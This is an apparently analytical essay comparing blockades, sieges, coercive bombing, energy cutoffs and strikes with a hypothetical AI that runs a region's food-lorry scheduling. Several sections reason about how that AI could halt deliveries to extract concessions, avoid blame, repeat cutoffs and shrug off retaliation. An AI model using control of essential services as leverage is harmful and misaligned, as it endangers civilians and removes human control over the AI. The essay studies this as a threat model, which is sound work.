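Germans did not have enough to eat in the First World War, when Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914 until July 1919, eight months after the armistice. In December 1918 the German health office attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade, while a study published ten years later put the number at about 424,000. The true figure is hard to establish because influenza killed many weakened people in 1918, and because Germany had worsened its own shortage by sending farm workers and horses to the army. For most of the Second World War, Germans had enough to eat, with about as many calories as the British.

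Hunger contributed to the strikes and unrest that ended in the revolution of November 1918. But the German government had already asked for an armistice in early October, after its generals said the army could not win. The blockade may have had more influence on the peace treaty. Germany could no longer fight by then, and although the Allies began letting in food in the spring of 1919, they lifted the blockade only after Germany had ratified the treaty.

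Leningrad is the best-known example of a starving city that did not surrender. German and Finnish forces cut its land routes in September 1941, and the siege lasted until January 1944. In the first winter, the bread ration for office workers and dependants fell to 125 grams a day. The Soviet authorities counted about 630,000 civilian deaths, and later estimates run from 800,000 to a million.

The siege of Leningrad hardly tested coercion, although the city's endurance was extraordinary. In September 1941 Hitler's headquarters ordered the army to refuse any offer of surrender, because Germany did not want to feed the inhabitants. Under Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force, this was brute force, since no concession by the inhabitants would have spared them. In any case, the decision to surrender belonged to Stalin, who was in Moscow and had food. Some supplies also still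 reached the city across Lake Ladoga.

### What made Japan surrender

By the summer of 1945 the United States had almost completely blockaded Japan and was burning its cities. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan imported 19% of its calories, and the average person ate about 2,000 a day. Average intake had since fallen to about 1,680, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Air attacks, including the atomic bombings, killed about 330,000 civilians.

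The Survey's researchers also interviewed a cross-section of Japanese civilians. The share who had thought Japan could not win rose from 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. Nearly two-thirds said they had reached a point where they personally could not go on. A quarter of these people cited shortages of food and other supplies as the reason, but more cited air attacks.

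Even so, the Survey thought that most Japanese would have gone on obeying, and passively faced death, if the Emperor had ordered it. The ruling factions treated public opinion as only one consideration among many. All six members of the council that directed the war wanted to end it, but three would accept unconditional surrender and three wanted to fight on unless they obtained certain conditions. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August. The council remained split in the same way, and the prime minister brought in the Emperor, who decided to surrender.

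In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan for an invasion. This is a confident counterfactual claim, and it relies partly on what Japan's defeated leaders told American officials. Some historians think the atomic bombs were decisive because they gave the peace party a reason to involve the Emperor. Others, notably Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, give more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate.

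Civilian suffering probably played some part in Japan's surrender. According to the Survey, one important reason was that the leaders realised they could no longer protect a population that was losing its will to continue. But Japan had also lost most of its merchant fleet and faced invasion, so its surrender is weak evidence that hunger alone could have forced it to give in.

### Punishment and denial from the air

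Before he rejected most of the supposed successes of economic sanctions, Robert Pape studied coercive bombing. His 1996 book *Bombing to Win* covers 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, with detailed studies of Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. For each campaign he asked whether the target accepted the attacker's political demands and, if so, how far bombing was responsible. In *Hammer and Anvil*, his 2022 restatement, Pape reports that punishing civilians rarely if ever worked. Coercion succeeded mostly through denial, when the target became convinced that it could not win what it was fighting for.

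The clearest comparison is Vietnam, where the United States bombed the North twice with different results. From 1965 to 1968, bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In 1972, similar bombing helped bring the North to negotiate and halt its operations for several years, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which needed fuel, vehicles and massed troops that aircraft could destroy.

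Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) tested the argument on attempts at coercion by air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 53 cases, of which 19, or 36%, succeeded. Horowitz and Reiter used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success while holding the others constant. They found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable and less likely to work when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, but that greater civilian vulnerability made no difference.

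Whether the target was a democracy made no difference either. This counts against the idea that punishment fails mainly because dictators can ignore their people. However, with only 53 cases, the model could easily have failed to detect a modest effect, and the result may be biased because attackers do not choose their targets at random.

Pape's critics have mostly attacked his treatment of strategic bombing as a whole. *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) describes several of their objections. John Warden, a retired air force colonel, argued that Pape undervalued attacks on leaders and focused too much on fights over territory. Barry Watts thought Pape left too little room for chance and uncertainty. Venable and Lukasik themselves object that Pape credits bombing only if the target gives in long before complete defeat. By that standard, the bombing of Germany counts as a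 failure, even though it made the ground armies' advance much easier.

There is more disagreement about Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, until its president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave up control of the province. Pape accepts that this may be the one case in a century in which punishing civilians worked, but he thinks Milosevic was more afraid of an invasion, for which NATO had placed over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Venable and Lukasik point out that attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo achieved little, and that Milosevic became willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argue that Pape underrates how much bombing reinforces other kinds of pressure. Venable and Lukasik still agree with Pape that bombing civilians to turn them against their leaders is unlikely to work.

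Bombing an essential service can both hurt civilians and weaken an army. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that German officials worried more about attacks on transport, power and basic industries than about attacks on cities. The loss of 95 power stations would have removed over half of Germany's generating capacity. The Allies never targeted the grid, partly because they wrongly believed that Germany could easily move power between areas.

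### The Syrian districts that accepted terms

During the Syrian civil war, government forces surrounded rebel-held towns and districts and restricted food and medicine until the rebels agreed to leave. Rebels left the Old City of Homs in May 2014 after about two years under siege. In Daraya, near Damascus, they held out for almost four years before accepting terms in August 2016. The UN estimated that nearly 400,000 people lived under siege in Eastern Ghouta, a much larger area outside the capital. Rebels there surrendered in the spring of 2018.

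Hunger was only one cause of these agreements. The government also shelled and bombed the districts, and its troops had overrun most of eastern Ghouta before the last rebels there agreed to leave. Extreme hunger did not bring quick results either. In the mountain town of Madaya, 23 patients at one clinic starved to death in December 2015 and early January 2016, but the rebels did not leave until April 2017.

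Still, these sieges differed from Leningrad's in two ways that made yielding more likely. First, the besieged districts could expect little relief. UN convoys needed the government's permission to enter, rebel forces elsewhere could not break the sieges, and in 2017 the army closed the smuggling tunnels that had supplied eastern Ghouta. Second, the people who decided whether to yield were under siege themselves, whereas Stalin was in Moscow. Local commanders and councils negotiated for their own districts and lived with the shortages, though fighters often ate better than their neighbours.

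The government also usually offered fighters passage by bus to rebel-held territory, often with their families and light weapons. This solved much of the assurance problem, because the fighters no longer depended on the government's promise once they arrived. People who stayed behind had to trust an amnesty, and some later faced arrest or conscription.

The extremist group Islamic State besieged the government-held part of Deir ez-Zor, a city in eastern Syria, for more than two years. The area was not completely cut off, because the UN dropped food from aircraft from April 2016. The soldiers inside saw no safe way to surrender, because they knew that Islamic State had massacred prisoners elsewhere. They held out until the Syrian army reached them in September 2017. One contrasting case cannot prove which difference mattered most, but it suggests that hunger was not enough to make the soldiers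 give up when supplies were arriving and surrender looked fatal.

### Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system

Russia began a campaign against Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022 and has renewed it every autumn since. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russian strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. In January 2026 a single attack left more than 335,000 people in Kyiv without electricity, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

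The strikes have continued into this winter. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Russia badly damaged 26 energy sites on 13 October 2026 and left at least 600,000 people without power. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and late November, according to *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (ABC News, 2026). Most regions had scheduled outages, and one elderly woman in Kyiv had only a few hours of electricity a day in a building where heating, gas and water also stop when the power fails. Crews keep repairing the damage, but repeat strikes hit equipment before they can finish, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026).

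In late January 2026, when temperatures fell as low as −25°C, 88% of Ukrainians polled by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) said Russia meant the strikes to force a surrender, according to DW. KIIS has also repeatedly asked how long people are ready to endure the war, and whether Ukraine should give up the part of the Donbas region it still holds in return for American and European security guarantees. The table combines KIIS results reported by DW, by Interfax-Ukraine (2026), by Aris (2026) in *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*, and by Grushetskyi (2026) in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*.

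| KIIS poll in 2026 | Would endure as long as necessary | Reject giving up Donbas | Would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 65% | 52% | 40% |
| April | 48% | – | – |
| Late July to early August | 61% | – | – |
| October | 62–63% | 61% | 35% |
| Late November to early December | 55% | 61% | 33% |

Willingness to endure was highest during the worst of the cold and lowest in April. People may rally during an emergency and tire afterwards, but much else changed between the two polls. KIIS named the outages as one possible reason for the latest fall, along with attacks on civilians and political events. Most of the people who stopped choosing "as long as necessary" became unsure rather than choosing a shorter period. The share choosing "as long as necessary" fell from 76% to 63% in Kyiv but rose to 56% in the east, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026).

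Polls in a country at war may overstate resolve. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* notes that some people fear sounding unpatriotic, and that surveys miss refugees abroad and people living near the front. KIIS found 61% trust in Zelensky when it asked respondents about their own view, but 53% when it asked about an acquaintance's. People also give more conciliatory answers to questions about peace in general than to questions about territory. In a November poll reported in УНН's *72% украинцев считают, что территориальные уступки должен решать народ на референдуме* (2026), 50% put peace above victory and 40% the reverse. But in early February only 4.5% would have accepted all of Russia's conditions to end the war sooner, according to a Razumkov Centre poll reported by Interfax-Ukraine.

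KIIS also tested how much the promise matters. In its latest poll, it asked randomly chosen groups of 320 to 355 people different versions of the Donbas question. 19% would accept if Ukraine had to withdraw first and would then receive only limited American guarantees, compared with 42% if Western troops arrived first, with a duty to repel any new Russian attack. Grushetskyi puts the margin of error for each group at seven percentage points, so the difference is too large to be chance. Under the same bombardment, people were more willing to give up the same land when offered better protection against a second demand.

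### When nobody drops a bomb

A controller that stops a service without violence may escape blame more easily. A halt in deliveries could at first look like a software fault, whereas Russian missiles leave craters. The region's people might also blame their own government for closing the old dispatch offices, even if they knew exactly what the AI had done, as Germans blamed the Nazis for Allied bombs. A controller that kept its demand secret to avoid blame would lose some of this advantage, because people cannot press their government to accept a demand they don't know about.

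The controller can also end the harm much faster than a bomber can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker will bomb a power grid for another 30 days and that repairs will take 60 days after the bombing stops. The country faces 90 days of outages, and giving in today would prevent only 30 of them. If a controller had instead switched off an undamaged grid for the same 90 days, giving in could prevent all 90.

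Because the AI can restore the service so easily, it can also stop it again more easily. A bomber has to find new aircraft, missiles and targets, but a scheduling AI could withhold the next day's schedules as easily as the last. Like the Syrian districts, the regional government would be deciding for people close at hand, might have nobody else to run the lorries, and would have an offer to end the shortage. But the Syrian fighters who accepted terms left for territory the government did not control. Two million people cannot leave the region, so they would still depend on the AI after their government had given in.

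## Energy cutoffs between states

A supplier that cuts off a country's oil or gas may permanently lose that country as a customer. An AI that stopped the region's lorries would take the same risk if the government could find someone else to schedule them.

### From controlling the supply to winning a concession

The political scientist Karen Smith Stegen (2011), in *Deconstructing the “energy weapon”*, set out four steps by which a state turns energy into political power. First, the state gains control of the energy. Second, it gains control of the route to the customer. Third, it makes a demand, backed by a threat, a price rise or a cutoff. Fourth, the target gives way. Smith Stegen complained that most writing on Russian gas stopped at the third step and assumed the fourth followed.

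In three of the five Russian cases in the study, the target did not give in. The Baltic states lost gas in 1992 and 1993 but still made Russian troops leave. Georgia refused to sell Russia its pipelines after explosions cut off its gas in 2006, and Lithuania sold its refinery to a Polish company despite losing its Russian oil. All three had Western support, which Smith Stegen tentatively suggests helped them resist. Russia did better in the other two cases, both involving Ukraine.

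The fourth step is an outcome, so the test can identify a successful cutoff only after the fact. The test also leaves out the supplier's own losses from the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Control of supply | Control of route | Main demand | Main concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab producers, 1973–74 | Much of the world's traded oil | Little, since tankers can change course | Israeli withdrawal from land occupied in 1967 | Supportive statements from Europe and Japan |
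| Soviet Union against Lithuania, 1990 | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | An end to its independence drive | A 100-day suspension |
| Russia against Ukraine, 2006 and 2009 | Most of Ukraine's imports | Partial, since Ukraine owned the pipelines to Europe | A higher gas price | A higher gas price |
| Russia against the EU, 2021–23 | 45% of gas imports | Several pipelines, but not shipping | A new pipeline, payment in roubles, an end to sanctions | Some companies accepted the payment terms |
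| Russia against Moldova, 2025 | Nearly all of Transnistria's gas | Partial | Payment of a disputed debt | None |
| Iran in the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Only its own oil | Extensive, by attacking ships | An end to the war, and control of the strait | A truce that soon broke down |

### What Arab oil producers gained in 1973

On 16 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Persian Gulf producers raised their posted oil price by 70%. The next day the Arab exporters, except Iraq, agreed to cut production, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005). They planned further cuts of 5% a month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also began an embargo on the United States, which was arming Israel, and later extended it to the Netherlands. By December Arab output had fallen from about 20.8 million barrels a day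 to 15.8 million, and the non-communist world had lost about 9% of its oil.

The embargo was easier to evade than the production cut, because redirecting tankers could protect the Dutch but could not replace the lost output. On 14 December the CIA (1973) reported that much more Iranian and Indonesian oil was going to Rotterdam, the main Dutch port, mostly at Japan's expense.

The producers classified other countries as friendly, neutral or hostile. On 6 November the European Community's nine members signed a declaration calling on Israel to end its occupation. On 18 November the producers exempted all of them from the next cut except the Netherlands, even though it had signed too.

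An ABC News commentary argued that Europe and Japan changed their diplomacy to escape the cuts. The British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, denied any connection in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1973). He had called for Israeli withdrawal as early as 1970, so his denial is partly believable for Britain. It is harder to believe that the Nine agreed on a common position at that moment for unrelated reasons. The Nine acted before the cuts had done much harm. In late December the CIA still thought Western Europe had not been severely affected, though it expected oil supplies to be 15–17% below September's level by April if the cuts continued.

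Japan faced a more demanding request. Reuters reported that the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said that since Japan could not help militarily, it should cut relations with Israel. The United States urged Japan not to side with the Arabs. On 22 November Japan called for Israeli withdrawal and said it might reconsider its policy towards Israel, but it did not cut relations. The producers accepted this and in December classed Japan as friendly.

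The United States conceded least. It helped negotiate a limited Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal in January 1974, which it wanted for its own reasons. Most of the producers lifted their embargo on 18 March, although Israel still held most of the land it had occupied in 1967.

The producers gained financially at first. Their posted price rose from about $3 a barrel in early October to $11.65 in January. At that price, selling 25% less oil would still bring in nearly three times as much as before. The producers lost later, as importers used less oil per unit of output, built up reserves and bought from new producers outside the cartel. Importers also founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to coordinate their response to future shortages. Smith Stegen credits these changes with weakening the oil weapon.

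### Lithuania's 100-day suspension

Lithuania declared independence from the Soviet Union on 11 March 1990. In April the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave Lithuania two days to repeal laws that put independence into effect. On 18 April Moscow stopped supplying crude oil to Lithuania, and then cut off most of the country's natural gas. Lithuania had no other pipeline supplier, and Gorbachev added a naval blockade.

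Officials in Vilnius, the capital, closed bus routes and shut off some of the hot water, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lithuanians Dig In, as Vilnius Takes Offensive Against Moscow*. Lithuania retaliated by blocking exports from Soviet-run factories and cutting off electricity to Soviet army units. The Soviet blockade also made it harder for Moscow to supply Kaliningrad, a Soviet territory beyond Lithuania, according to The Interpreter's *25 Years Ago, Gorbachev’s Economic Blockade Failed*.

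On 23 May Lithuania offered to suspend the laws, but not the declaration, if Moscow agreed to talks. Los Angeles Times' *Lithuania to Hold Up Secession Laws if Talks Are OKd* (1990) quotes the speaker of Lithuania's parliament calling this "a retreat". The offer was not enough, and on 29 June parliament agreed to freeze the declaration for 100 days to allow negotiations. Oil shipments resumed the next day and gas three days later, according to Los Angeles Times' *Last of Kremlin’s Sanctions Lifted, Lithuania Says*.

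Lithuania's suspension of its independence declaration in 1990, after ten weeks, is the clearest case of a government yielding to an energy cutoff. But the concession was reversible, and parliament ended the suspension in December after talks produced nothing. Soviet troops then used force in January 1991, killing 14 civilians in Vilnius. Moscow recognised Lithuania's independence that September.

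### Russian gas and Ukraine

On 1 January 2006 the Russian state gas company Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine, cutting the flow by about 120 million cubic metres a day. It wanted $230 per thousand cubic metres instead of $50. Gas for the rest of Europe flowed through the same pipelines, and several countries soon reported shortages. Three days later the two sides settled on $95 for a mixture of Russian and cheaper Central Asian gas.

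The January 2009 cutoff lasted longer. After another dispute over prices and debts, Gazprom stopped Ukraine's gas on 1 January. By 7 January it had also stopped the gas that crossed Ukraine to Europe, about 300 million cubic metres a day. Bulgaria and Slovakia had few alternatives and ran short almost at once. Ukraine held out by reversing its pipelines to carry stored gas from west to east. Supplies resumed on 20 January under a ten-year contract with a much higher price. Gazprom lost more than $1 billion in sales, and its reputation for reliability suffered.

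Ukraine gave way on price both times, but sellers often withhold goods from customers who won't pay. Smith Stegen also suspected that Russia used the 2009 cutoff to win European support for Nord Stream, a pipeline that would bypass Ukraine by carrying gas under the Baltic Sea. Sweden and Finland approved it that November, but they had obtained environmental concessions, so the timing is weak evidence that the cutoff persuaded them.

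Russia's political demands concerned its Black Sea Fleet, based in the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol. In September 1993 Russia cut Ukraine's gas supply by 25% a week before a summit, then offered to cancel much of Ukraine's debt in return for nearly the whole fleet. President Leonid Kravchuk agreed, but parliament did not ratify the deal. In 2010 a more pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, extended the fleet's lease from 2017 to 2042 in return for cheaper gas. Smith Stegen counted this as a success for years of energy pressure, though Yanukovych's election may explain the extension equally well. When Ukrainians drove him from power in 2014, Russia took Crimea, including Sevastopol, by force.

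Ukraine stopped buying gas directly from Russia in November 2015. It bought from companies in the EU instead, some of it originally Russian.

### Europe's lost Russian gas

In 2021 the EU bought about 150 billion cubic metres of Russian gas, 45% of its gas imports. Gazprom met its long-term contracts that autumn but sold little beyond them, and it left its own European storage sites unusually empty. In October President Vladimir Putin said Russia could send more gas almost immediately if Germany approved Nord Stream 2, a second Baltic pipeline. Germany halted the approval process on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

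Russia's next demand was narrower. From April it required buyers in "unfriendly" countries to pay through an account at a Russian bank, which would convert their euros into roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Russia cut off their gas on 27 April. Finland and several companies elsewhere also refused and were cut off. But Italy's Eni and other large buyers opened the accounts. The new terms gave Russia little it could use against them later, and accepting them cost much less than losing the gas.

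Gazprom then cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 in June to 40% of its capacity of 167 million cubic metres a day, blaming sanctions for delaying the return of a repaired turbine from Canada. In July Canada waived its sanctions so that the turbine could go back, but Gazprom said the paperwork was inadequate and reduced the flow to 20%. It stopped the flow altogether at the end of August, and on 5 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that full supplies would not resume until the West lifted its sanctions. Europeans had little reason to believe that lifting them would restore the gas, since Gazprom had cut the flow further after Canada's waiver.

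Explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes on 26 September, so Gazprom could not have restored full service even if Europe had then accepted Russia's terms. Putin offered to send gas through the surviving pipe, but Germany declined.

The benchmark European gas price was about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021. It reached nearly €340 in August 2022, partly because storage operators were buying at almost any price, French nuclear reactors were out of service, and drought had reduced hydropower. It fell below €50 in February 2023.

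| European Union | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas from Russia, billion cubic metres | 150 | 79 | 43 |
| Russian share of gas imports | 45% | 24% | 15% |
| Liquefied gas from all countries, billion cubic metres | 80 | 130 | 120 |
| Storage filled on 1 November | 77% | 95% | 99% |

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) travels by ship, so Europe could outbid other buyers for it. In 2022 the EU bought about 71 billion cubic metres less gas from Russia than in 2021, imported about 50 billion more as LNG and used about 55 billion less. Some of the LNG was Russian. Germany, which had no LNG terminal when the war began, opened its first in December 2022.

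The EU asked its members to cut gas use by 15% between August 2022 and March 2023, and they cut it by about 18%. Households turned down their heating and factories switched fuels, but some plants closed. A mild winter and weak Chinese demand for LNG helped. Governments set aside about €650 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices. Pakistan and other poorer importers could not match Europe's bids for LNG, so some of the harm fell on countries of which Russia had demanded nothing.

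The cutoff did not change European policy towards Ukraine in the way Russia wanted. The EU adopted more sanctions in October and December 2022, and Germany agreed in January 2023 to send tanks. Hungary remained more accommodating to Russia and received extra gas, but its government had been friendly to Moscow before the war.

Dependence on Russian gas did make Europe more cautious, though. The EU banned most Russian oil in 2022 but not Russian gas, because Germany and others feared the consequences. Its negotiators agreed only in December 2025 on a law to end Russian gas imports by late 2027. This dependence seems to have deterred a ban for several years, even though Russia failed to make Europe lift its existing sanctions by cutting off most of the gas.

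### Moldova and the Strait of Hormuz

Gazprom stopped supplying Moldova on 1 January 2025 and demanded $709 million for old debts, most of which Moldova disputed. A contract for sending gas across Ukraine expired the same day, but Gazprom could have used a route through Turkey and the Balkans. Most of the harm fell on Transnistria, a breakaway region that Russia supports and had supplied with almost free gas. Homes there lost heating and hot water, and most factories closed. The rest of Moldova bought gas and electricity elsewhere at higher prices.

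Moldova did not pay. Transnistria began receiving gas from the European market in February, paid for first by an EU grant and then by Russian financing. The cutoff had mainly hurt the people in Moldova who were friendliest to Russia, and Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority in September.

Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was far larger and more violent. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by attacking ships in the strait and laying mines. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March called the resulting disruption the largest in the oil market's history. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at $126 a barrel.

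Iran controlled the route through the Strait of Hormuz but not its neighbours' oil, and its demands kept changing. In March it offered safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors. In April it linked reopening the strait to a ceasefire in Lebanon. The United States began blockading Iranian ports that month and lifted the blockade in June, when a preliminary agreement to end the war took effect, according to KSL's *US lifts blockade of Iran*. Within days Iran said it had closed the strait again because of Israeli attacks on Lebanon, according to Arab News' *The Strait of Hormuz’s future is unsettled even as more ships venture* (2026). The United States denied that the strait was closed.

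The agreement broke down in July. Iran reportedly struck Qatari and Saudi tankers, apparently to press its claim to control the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Hormuz Standoff Risks Chronic Instability for Gulf Oil Flows* (Bousso, 2026). The United States bombed Iran and resumed its blockade. Yet in August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait together. By 19 November, the two countries had agreed on proposed shipping routes but had not put a permanent arrangement into effect, according to *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* (Hilotin, 2026).

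Iran may therefore gain a recognised role in running the strait. This cannot be credited to the closure alone, because the two sides were also bombing each other. The shortage ended before the dispute did. In October world oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026) reported that Gulf exports had recovered even though attacks on ships continued. But part of the adjustment came from people going without oil, since demand in the second quarter had been about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

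### How fast buyers switch and how much suppliers lose

Unlike gas in a pipeline, oil on a tanker can be redirected. An older commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, *Russian threats are just gas*, concluded from this that an "oil weapon" does not exist, because a country that loses one supplier can buy from others on the world market. This explains well why oil still reached the Netherlands despite the embargo, but the argument fails when world supply falls, as it did after the production cuts of 1973 and the closure of Hormuz.

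Pipelines also make the seller dependent on the buyer. Smith Stegen describes scholars who expected this to restrain Russia, since it could not easily sell the gas it sent to Europe to anyone else. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Does Russia have a potent gas weapon?*, written before the 2022 invasion, argued that buyers could respond to threats by diversifying and that the EU was already doing so. Both arguments were partly right. Russia cut off the gas anyway, and the EU had diversified so little that Russia still supplied 45% of its gas imports in 2021. But after the cutoff, Europe found other suppliers, and the loss of sales hurt Russia.

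At first, prices rose so much that Gazprom reported a record profit of 2.5 trillion roubles for the first half of 2022, despite selling less gas to Europe. In 2023 it lost 629 billion roubles, about $7 billion, its first annual loss in more than 20 years. Russia sold the EU 107 billion cubic metres less gas that year than in 2021. A billion cubic metres contains roughly 10 million MWh, so at the early 2021 price of €20 per MWh the missing sales were worth about €21 billion a year. Russia's main pipeline to China could carry only 38 billion cubic metres a year, and it drew on different gas fields from those that supplied Europe. In 2024 arbitrators awarded the German company Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Gazprom had failed to deliver.

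Europe's worst shortage lasted from about June 2022 to February 2023, although gas there remained more expensive than before the crisis. Russia has gone without most of the European market for more than four years. If its leaders expected this, it did not deter them, presumably because they cared more about Ukraine. The prospect of losing a customer can restrain a supplier, but only from pressing demands that matter less to it than the customer does.

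### Would an AI lose as much?

An AI that stopped the region's lorries would lose its fees during the cutoff, and perhaps afterwards too. If the region paid €2 million a day (an invented figure), the AI would lose €28 million during the 14 days the region needs to rebuild its dispatch offices. If the region never came back as a customer, the AI would lose €730 million a year.

But a scheduling company's computing capacity is easier to resell than Siberian gas, because the same computers could serve another customer the next day. If that customer paid 80% as much, the company's annual loss would fall to €146 million.

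The AI might also lose other customers. If it served 50 regions, the other 49 would see what had happened and start looking for alternatives. Regions that had kept their dispatchers could leave within weeks, but those that had closed their offices would have to keep paying the AI until they found a replacement. Threatening one region would therefore be less risky for the AI if its customers depended on it more.

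Losing fees would restrain a misaligned AI only if it needed the money. It might care more about losing electricity or maintenance, which the region could withhold in retaliation, as Lithuania withheld power from the Soviet army. This retaliation would have little effect if the AI's data centres were in another country, and even less once the region had handed over its power stations to the AI.

The region would also have less time to prepare than Europe had. The AI gave it four days' notice, whereas Russia cut Nord Stream 1 in stages over the summer, when Europeans needed little heating, so they had months to fill their gas storage.

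## Strikes by workers who run essential services

Striking workers can stop a service by not working, even though the mines, power stations or airports they run belong to somebody else. An AI that stopped the region's lorries would be in much the same position, since it would own neither the lorries nor the food. Gazprom, by contrast, owned the gas it withheld.

### How a few people can stop a service

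Strikers have leverage when a service needs their work and nobody else can take it over soon enough. Even a small group can have this leverage. If a hypothetical city's power station needed 30 control-room engineers and no one else knew the plant, those 30 could black out the city on their own by striking. They could then offer to return in exchange for higher pay or a change of policy.

Strikers lose their wages from the first day, while the target may have enough supplies to last for weeks. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the strikers' savings or the target's reserves run out first. Because strikers need their wages, their promise to return to work is also believable, though this need doesn't stop them from striking again the next year.

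| Strike | Possible replacements | Reserves | Strikers' losses | Public support | Could soldiers run the service? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 1920 | Almost none | None for power or administration | A few days' wages | Broad | They did not restore it | Coup collapsed |
| British miners, 1972 | None in time | Nearly gone after five weeks | Seven weeks' wages | 52–57% sympathised | They could move coal but not run power stations | Large pay rise |
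| British miners, 1973–74 | None in time | Stretched by rationing | Overtime, then about four weeks' wages | Election gave no clear verdict | As in 1972 | Change of government and a pay rise |
| Northern Ireland, May 1974 | Managers, who refused | Electricity fell on the first day | Up to two weeks' wages | Much of the Protestant majority | Not without the managers | Government fell |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | None | More than 11,000 jobs | Low | Partly | Strike failed |
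| British miners, 1984–85 | Working miners, oil and nuclear power | Outlasted the strike | Up to a year's wages | 26–33% sympathised | They could move coal | Strike failed |

### The strike that helped end a coup

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of at least 5,000 men occupied the centre of Berlin, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Nearly all senior commanders had refused to defend the elected government. As its ministers fled the city, the Social Democrats among them called a general strike.

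Up to 12 million people joined the general strike against Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Germany in March 1920. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. Kapp had soldiers in the ministries, but most civil servants refused to work for him, so he had nobody to carry out his orders. Administrative work can't be stockpiled, so the refusal affected his government immediately. He promised new elections and threatened strikers with execution, but neither got them back to work, and the coup collapsed after four days.

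The strike succeeded partly because some commanders deserted Kapp's military partner, General von Lüttwitz, and politicians of the centre and right negotiated the plotters' departure by offering them an amnesty. It also gave workers no lasting power over the army. When some strikers in the Ruhr industrial region turned to armed revolt, the restored government sent in troops, who killed more than 1,000 of them.

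### How British miners won twice

British miners went on strike for higher pay on 9 January 1972. Coal then supplied 75% of the country's electricity. *Governing in Hard Times* (Hughes, 2012) shows from Cabinet papers that the government had built up coal stocks but had not foreseen that pickets would make most of them unusable. By 14 February the electricity board had about 8 million tons of coal but could get at only 2.6 million, enough for ten days. Its oil, gas and nuclear stations could meet about a quarter of normal demand.

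The closure of the Saltley coke depot in Birmingham, the best-known event of the strike, did little to cause this shortage because power stations could not burn coke. Some 15,000 pickets forced the police to close the depot on 10 February, the day after ministers had decided to appoint a court of inquiry. The court recommended a large pay rise, and the miners went back to work on 28 February.

Hughes thinks the offer that ministers approved on 9 February would almost certainly have averted the strike if the miners had received it the previous autumn. By February the miners had lost a month's pay, and their leaders wanted more to make up for it.

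Power cuts did not turn the public against the miners. In private polling for the governing Conservatives, 54% thought the strike was justified on 1 February, and 66% thought so on 14 February, after the cuts had begun. Many people blamed the government for handling the dispute badly.

Soldiers could have driven coal to the power stations, but ministers feared violent clashes with the pickets. The army could not run the stations. Frank Armstrong, one of the officials who reviewed emergency plans later that year, wrote that "you can do everything with bayonets except work power stations". The officials considered troops, volunteers and a no-strike agreement, and found no good answer.

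According to Hughes, the concession the miners won in 1972 gave them the confidence to act again in autumn 1973, when the jump in oil prices had made coal more valuable. They began by refusing overtime. Ministers had vowed not to give in a second time, and from January 1974 they limited most commercial users to three days of electricity a week to conserve coal.

British coal miners began a full strike in February 1974, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election for the end of the month. He lost his majority, although his party won slightly more votes than Labour. The new Labour government settled with the miners. The strike contributed to Heath's defeat, but inflation and the oil crisis also hurt him.

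### Two weeks in Northern Ireland

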